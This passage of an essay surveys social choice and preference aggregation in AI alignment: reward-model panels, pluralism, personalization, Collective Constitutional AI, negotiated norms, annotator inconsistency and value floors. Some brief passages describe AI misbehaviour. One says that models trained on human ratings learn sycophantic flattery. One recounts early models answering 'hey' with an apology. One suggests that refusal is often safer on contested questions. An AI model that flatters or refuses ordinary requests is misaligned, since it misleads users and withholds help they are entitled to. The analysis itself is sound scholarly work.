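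Such a panel can represent a Condorcet cycle, which no single reward model can. Three reward models with equal weight, one for each of Condorcet's rankings, reproduce all three two-thirds majorities exactly. The panel requires only the vote shares, not information about who gave which answer.

The panel can be small, however large the population is. Suppose the developer could draw k people at random and copy each person's preferences into a reward model. If a share p of the population prefers y to y′, the share of the panel that prefers y would differ from p, with a squared error that averages p(1 − p)/k over random draws and so never averages more than 1/(4k). For any population, some panel of k reward models must therefore have a squared error of at most 1/(4k), averaged over comparisons. Twenty-five models are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. A typical error of 1 point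 could take 2,500, which is too many large models to train.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated panel is NP-hard, even with one prompt and every win probability known. They therefore build the panel one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, and they reweight the whole panel after each addition. In tests with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, panels of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

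That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it treats a single reward model as one voter who fully supports the majority's choice. On a 70/30 pair, this gives a squared error of at least 0.09. But a Bradley–Terry reward model can also be read as predicting 70% for that pair, which gives no error. The panel's real advantages are that it can represent cyclic preferences and that each of its reward models is a consistent point of view from which a developer can train a separate policy.

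Some of those points of view might be extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than the best single reward model does, without losing much calibration. But this guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. In HelpSteer2, the average majority is 74%, so even the best single reward model disagrees with a random annotator 26% of the time. The theorem guarantees that outliers hold no more than a third of the panel's weight only if an outlier is defined as a reward model that disagrees more than four times as often as that, which would be over 100% of the time.

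A panel of reward models can be calibrated on every pair of responses and still misrepresent people's choices among three or more. Suppose all six rankings of responses A, B and C are equally common. A panel of two reward models, one ranking them A, B, C and the other C, B, A, matches the population exactly on every pair. But neither model ranks B first, although a third of the population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that fixing this would require richer feedback, such as full rankings or a choice of the best of several responses.

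### A range of views, a chosen view or matching shares

A developer can use such a panel for three purposes, which researchers call kinds of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) explains them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the range of positions that people hold. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A steerable model argues from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as the needs of people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does. If half of people want many more car-free streets, the model calls for them in half of its answers. With a panel of policies, the developer can show several policies' answers side by side, let the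 user pick a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

A reply that sets out several views is still a single response, and people will disagree about whether they like it. The long answer to the necklace prompt went through the factors to consider, but 30% of people would still prefer the short one.

Success at one kind of pluralism doesn't imply success at another, and a model can match the overall share of people who hold each view while making large errors about the groups within that population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. Distributional claims therefore need checking group by group. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works on the subject and found 29 that specified both a kind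 of pluralism and a real group of people to measure it against. Four of these assessed the range of views in a model's answers, and none did so for particular countries or demographic groups.

### A model for each user

Personalization goes furthest, giving each user their own reward function. No single user answers enough questions to train a large model from scratch, so most methods learn one set of features from everyone's answers and compute each user's reward as a weighted sum of those features. With ten features, the system only has to learn ten weights for each new user.

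Personalizing the assistant to each user removes much of the aggregation problem. In Arrow's terms, each user becomes the dictator of their own conversations, which is not objectionable. Users also have less reason to misreport their preferences, because a false answer mainly makes their own assistant worse, although it still slightly affects the features that all users share.

Kang shows that such a system learns fastest when users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change somebody's best reply. In the model, a user sends a prompt, the system samples a few replies from its current policy for that user, the user picks the best, and the system refits the features and everyone's weights. The loss is the reward that users miss because the system's top choice isn't their best reply. With enough diversity, the total loss stays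 below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. If there are two features, two users who each care about a different one can be diverse enough, but a thousand users who all care about the same one are not.

If the condition fails, the total loss grows at least logarithmically for a natural class of learning methods. A logarithmic loss only about doubles between a thousand conversations and a million, so a system without enough diversity could still work well. Kang also assumes that each user's best reply beats all the others by some minimum margin. This rarely holds for a language model, because its best reply can nearly always be reworded into another that is just as good, so Kang treats differences too small to notice as no difference.

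Personalized methods have had mixed results in practice. Kang cites studies in which they beat ordinary methods, and another in which ordinary methods often did as well or better, both at predicting users' choices and at producing good final replies.

Personalization also has drawbacks that better learning won't remove. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* gives the same worry as a reason to prefer a small panel. Sen's theorem also remains a problem. In the earlier example about swearing, Ann and Ben each care about how the assistant talks to the other, so giving them separate assistants leaves them with one outcome when both prefer another.

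### When a few rankings can't stand for many

A developer might use a handful of models instead of one for everybody or one for each person. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether k rankings can fairly represent n people's rankings. Their condition for pairs, pairwise proportionality, is that if at least a fraction t/k of the people prefer one response to another, at least t of the k rankings should place it higher. With four people and two rankings, a preference shared by all four people must appear in both rankings, and a preference shared by two or three must appear in at least one.

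For any k of two or more and any n of at least k + 2, some set of n people's rankings has no proportional summary made up of k rankings. One example, with four people and a summary of two rankings, uses 24 responses arranged in four rings of six. Going round each ring, every response is preferred to the next, alternately by two people and by all four.

Neither of the two output rankings can follow a whole ring, because it would have to put a response above itself. Each must therefore follow at least one two-person preference in every ring, or the other would have to follow the whole ring. All four people also agree on preferences that lead from the end of any two-person preference in one ring to the start of any in the next. Whichever two-person preferences an output ranking follows, the unanimous ones join them into a loop through all four rings, which no ranking can follow.

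The theorem doesn't contradict the finding that small panels are enough for approximate calibration. A calibrated panel can have weights and only has to be nearly right on average over pairs, whereas pairwise proportionality has to hold for every pair at once. The failures may also be rare. A computer search found that with four people and two rankings, a proportional summary always exists for up to seven responses.

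Other kinds of proportionality are always achievable in polynomial time. A developer can ensure that a response in the top five of half the people's rankings is also in the top five of half the output rankings (rounded down). The same holds for groups of responses, so if half the people rank the same three responses above all the others, in any order, half the output rankings can too.

Pairwise proportionality is always possible if preferences are single-peaked, as they may be when responses differ only in length. A summary can then meet all three conditions, and its rankings are also single-peaked. As with Condorcet cycles and strategic lying, the problem is far easier to handle when people disagree about one quality than when they disagree about several.

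### Decisions with a single outcome

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A hospital with one kidney can give it to only one patient, and a street is either open to cars or closed. A company also has to decide for everyone whether its model will help write malware, because the victims are people other than the user. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one choice is useful when a system has to act.

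Choosing at random doesn't help much when a decision is made only once. A lottery gives everyone a chance beforehand, but one side then gets everything and the other nothing, and the results about single winners apply in full. Random choice works better when thousands of users send the same prompt, because a policy that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time serves both sides roughly in proportion.

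Designers don't always want a system's answers to vary. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* suggests that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a reply that reflects the views of part of the public. Someone still has to decide which questions are too sensitive, and that decision is the same for every user.

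## Whether aggregated preferences are the right target

The theorems take people's preferences as given and describe how well a rule can combine them. Some researchers think AI developers should ask a different question. One group accepts that no rule is perfect and wants developers to choose one openly. Others want systems to follow agreed norms. Some doubt that annotators' answers record preferences at all, and some would exclude certain preferences before combining the rest.

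### Choosing a rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues treat Arrow's theorem as a reason to compare imperfect aggregation rules. Developers who don't choose a rule still use one, because standard reward modelling is close to a Borda count.

Some researchers want developers to decide explicitly whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Ideally, everyone a system affects would have a say, with someone else speaking for small children and animals. In practice, a developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. People could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

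Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy for annotators and easy to train on, but it would reveal nothing about their values. Free-form comments reveal much more. They are harder to train on, but a language model could translate them into ratings.

A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and a published voting rule could combine the jurors' rankings into a single ranking for the reward model to learn from. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and hold a vote among these simulated people each time a user sends a prompt. The second method needs no jury for new prompts, but it gives a lot of power to whoever builds the predictor.

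In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) objects that society has no single aggregate view for a system to follow. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues ask almost the same questions, but Baum thinks they weaken the ethical case for using social choice at all, because the result depends on the designers' answers. Putting the rule to a vote wouldn't settle this, because that vote would need a rule too. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people could also bias the result by changing who makes up society, for example through fertility policy, a tactic that a strategyproof rule would not prevent.

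Openness still has some value. If a company discloses its rule, as Mishra also recommends, outsiders can at least see what to object to.

### A constitution from a thousand people

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public what principles a chatbot should follow. They used Constitutional AI, in which an AI judge compares responses using a written list of principles, called the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. The participants matched the population on age, gender, income and region.

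They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) Moderators reduced the statements to 275. An algorithm then sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one about twice as large as the other, and scored each statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

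The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would have scored 0.70 and failed, despite 90% support overall, while one with 86% support in each group would have passed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little unfair, because the formula was meant to prevent a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If a tenth of each group opposes a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes, however strongly the opponents feel. With three groups instead of two, the same cut-off would require about 90% support in each. And because the algorithm forms the groups from votes on all the statements, a statement's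 score can depend on how people voted on unrelated ones, much as a Borda score depends on irrelevant alternatives.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its answers to opinion-poll questions resembled Americans' answers less, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's emphasis on impartiality. People may want an assistant that doesn't share their views, so matching the population's opinions and following its wishes can be different goals.

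Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post about the experiment, is unusually frank about how much the organisers decided:

- They admitted only people who had recently discussed or read about generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in a pilot.
- They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution.
- They merged duplicates, although keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better.
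- They reworded the statements as instructions for the AI judge.
- They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.
- They reduced the weight on harmlessness in training after early models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful behaviour.

The cut-off also removed the sharpest conflicts. One statement put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither made it into the constitution. The exercise therefore found principles that most people share and left out the disagreements that the impossibility theorems are about.

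Even shared principles conflict when a model applies them. The public's constitution includes one principle that answers should be clear and concise and another that they should give balanced information covering all sides. For the necklace prompt in the first section, the 53-word response better fits the first principle and the 356-word response better fits the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters, which brings the problem of combining conflicting rankings back into the training process.

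### Norms in place of preferences

The classic argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Suppose response X gives one person a utility of 1 and another 0, Y does the reverse, and Z gives each of them 0.4. To protect whoever would be worse off, a system might rank Z above both X and Y. If it follows expected utility theory, it must then prefer Z to a coin toss between X and Y. But the coin toss gives each person 0.5 on average, so both people would prefer the toss.

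*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the premises. It argues that people often can't compare two options, that rational agents needn't follow the axioms, and that comparing utilities between people requires a moral justification that the theory doesn't provide. It also points out that annotators rarely report what they want for themselves. They usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their answers are evidence about a standard. If most people say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, their answers measure enjoyment well enough but don't establish that the model should write them, and it may be right to give the copyright holders a veto.

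On this view, a system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user, flag uncertainty about what the user wants, and refuse to harm others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that optimizing for everyone's preferences is intractable. They think a single powerful system that inferred what all humans want and planned accordingly would face the problem Austrian economists raised about central planning, which is that no planner can gather and process enough information to run an economy well. Some problems of planning under uncertainty are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Others are solvable but at least NP-hard, and the hardest of these provably have no fast algorithm. Markets and other decentralized arrangements can sometimes need exponentially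 less computation than central planning.

This is a good argument against running the world with one system, but it has little to do with disagreement, since planning the world's future for one person's benefit would be just as hard. It also doesn't apply to a chatbot that chooses among a few replies, where finding the one with the highest average utility only requires adding up the utilities for each reply. The political argument is more convincing. No company has an incentive to build an impartial planner for humanity, and whoever did build one would hold immense power.

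### Whether norms avoid the aggregation problem

If people rank three or more possible norms in conflicting ways, Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings as it does to rankings of responses. A rule that ranks one norm above another only when everyone does avoids the theorem, while still satisfying unanimity and independence and having no dictator. But it gives every person a veto, and it doesn't rank norms when people disagree about their order.

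What happens without an agreement then becomes very important. Suppose readers and authors negotiate over models that imitate published stories, and each possible norm has the following value to them:

| Norm | Readers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation for a small fee | 3 | 1 |
| Imitation for a large fee | 2 | 2 |
| Imitation only with permission | 1 | 3 |

If failing to agree is worth 0 to both readers and authors, both prefer any of these norms to no agreement, but they still have to choose one. If models may imitate freely until there is an agreement, failing to agree is worth 2.5 to readers and 0 to authors, and only the small fee is better for both. Whoever sets the starting point therefore in effect chooses the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that a fair agreement may require a fair starting position, but people can also disagree about which starting position is fair.

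Proponents of aligning AI with shared norms instead of aggregated preferences offer several answers to the worry that people won't agree on the norms. Systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Each group could run its own version of a system that barely affects outsiders. Proponents also argue that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

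The last point has some support. In the public constitution experiment, the typical statement had a gap of about 75 percentage points between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed. But people can endorse a general principle and disagree about what it requires, as with the necklace responses. Using hypothetical agreement also requires someone to work out what people would accept, which is a way of combining their views. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment often relies implicitly on social aggregation.

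Norms may therefore make the problem smaller without removing it. People have to agree on a few constraints instead of ranking every possible response, and they can leave the rest to individual users.

### Answers without a preference behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues) argues that researchers should check what annotators' answers mean before combining them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. People also construct preferences on the spot. For example, they may choose A over B in a direct comparison but then rate B higher.

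The paper examines PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

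One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of any preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, and one to a real but unsettled view. The researchers classified these cases themselves and had selected them for inconsistency, so the counts don't show what share of all annotations reflects no preference.

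The earlier figures for removing the most inconsistent annotators (18.6% of harm verdicts reversed and a shift of more than 13 points) come from PluriHarms. The abstract attributes the shift to this filtering, but in the results section it is the gap between two halves of the annotators, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by only about half that gap.

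Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards permissive judgements, but part of the pattern could come from the rating scale. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score above 90 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Filtering might then remove people who make finer distinctions, and it would make the resulting model stricter. Conitzer and colleagues asked whether developers could abuse corrections of this kind to get rid of inconvenient feedback. But demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a filter probably wouldn't silence one particular group. Nobody has yet shown that filtering produces better reward models.

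The theorems describe what a rule does with whatever rankings or comparisons it receives, so they remain true even if some answers are meaningless. Meaningless answers do, however, affect whether the output represents anybody. Suppose 40% of the answers on every pair are coin tosses. An observed split of 70/30 then corresponds to a split of about 83/17 among the sincere answers, but the order of the Borda scores stays the same.

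Uneven noise does more damage because it can change which option ranks first. Among the five annotators from earlier sections, B has a Borda score of 0.7 and A has 0.6. If half the answers comparing B with C are coin tosses and all other answers are sincere, B's win probability against C falls from 1 to 0.75. B's Borda score then drops to 0.575, which puts A first even though nobody's preferences have changed and the noisy comparison didn't involve A.

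Constructed preferences are a deeper problem because Arrow's theorem assumes that each person has a ranking, and strategyproofness assumes that each person has true preferences to misreport. If someone's choice depends on how an interface words the question, both assumptions fail for that person, and the interface's designer influences the result before any aggregation rule is applied. But not every annotator is like this. In PluriHarms, 71% of the ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent were within 15 points of each other. The theorems still apply fully to the many people whose stable views conflict.

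### A floor that some preferences fail

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, accept that preferences can be genuine but argue that developers should still refuse to follow some of them. They propose minimum standards that no preference can override. A system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It can't violate these limits to get better results, so it can't lie even when a lie would help the user. When no acceptable answer exists, it can refuse.

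Kazeev and Phan's best evidence against aggregated preferences as a target is sycophancy. People say they want honest and accurate answers but tend to reward agreement when they rate responses, so a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter. They also point to preferences that AI companies publicly reject. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and 67 countries still criminalize consensual sex between people of the same sex. A system that reflected the distribution of human values would have to accommodate such views where they are common. Kazeev and Phan raise the same objection to negotiated norms, since people who hold these values could negotiate norms that endorse them.

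Above the floor, they want a system to adapt to local language and customs and to present the range of reasonable views on questions such as growth versus conservation. The impossibility results therefore still apply to most everyday disagreements. The floor rules out some responses before anyone votes, just as Qiu's jury refuses to punish a smaller theft more harshly than a larger one. But if three acceptable responses remain and people can rank them in any order, Arrow's theorem still applies to those three.

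Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge of cultural bias by saying that each part of the floor has an external benchmark, with the accuracy of claims checked against reality and the competence of advice against outcomes. This works well for accuracy, but it doesn't exclude everything they want to exclude. Physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model could describe its harms accurately while helping a parent who accepts them. Kazeev and Phan also accept that choosing which outcome matters is a legitimate value judgement when people disagree about the goal. Lawfulness doesn't help either, because they define it as the predictable application of rules, and a state can apply an unjust law predictably. Rejecting such practices therefore requires someone to make a moral judgement about them.

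They want whoever maintains the floor to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They say this needs no new institution, since the people who run benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But those people's current influence doesn't explain why they should have the final say.

### Who decides

Companies now make nearly all of these decisions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it intends its model to have. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) criticizes the document for not mentioning the public experiment, even though the public's constitution and the company's earlier one shared only about half of their concepts. Abiri praises its seriousness but argues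 that publishing a set of values doesn't give a company democratic authority to impose them.

OpenAI has also consulted the public. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to sensitive prompts, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with a model applying the company's written rules. Internal reviewers then adopted some of the changes the feedback suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company left disagreements among participants for future research.

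A developer who openly chooses a voting rule can no longer claim that the result is simply what the public wants, since a different rule might have produced another winner. Negotiated norms leave some disputes unresolved, and whoever controls the default settles them. If the developer filters out unstable answers, some people lose their influence, and the choice of threshold can make the model stricter or more permissive. If the developer sets a floor, values that fall below it lose on the questions it covers, however many people hold them. Sahoo and colleagues propose ways to relax the trilemma, but someone still has to decide which demand to relax.

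Abiri wants public institutions to take over this authority, perhaps by having citizens draft the principles. A public body would still need a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule too. But citizens who disliked the result could vote out the people responsible, while users of a company's model can only complain or switch to another one.
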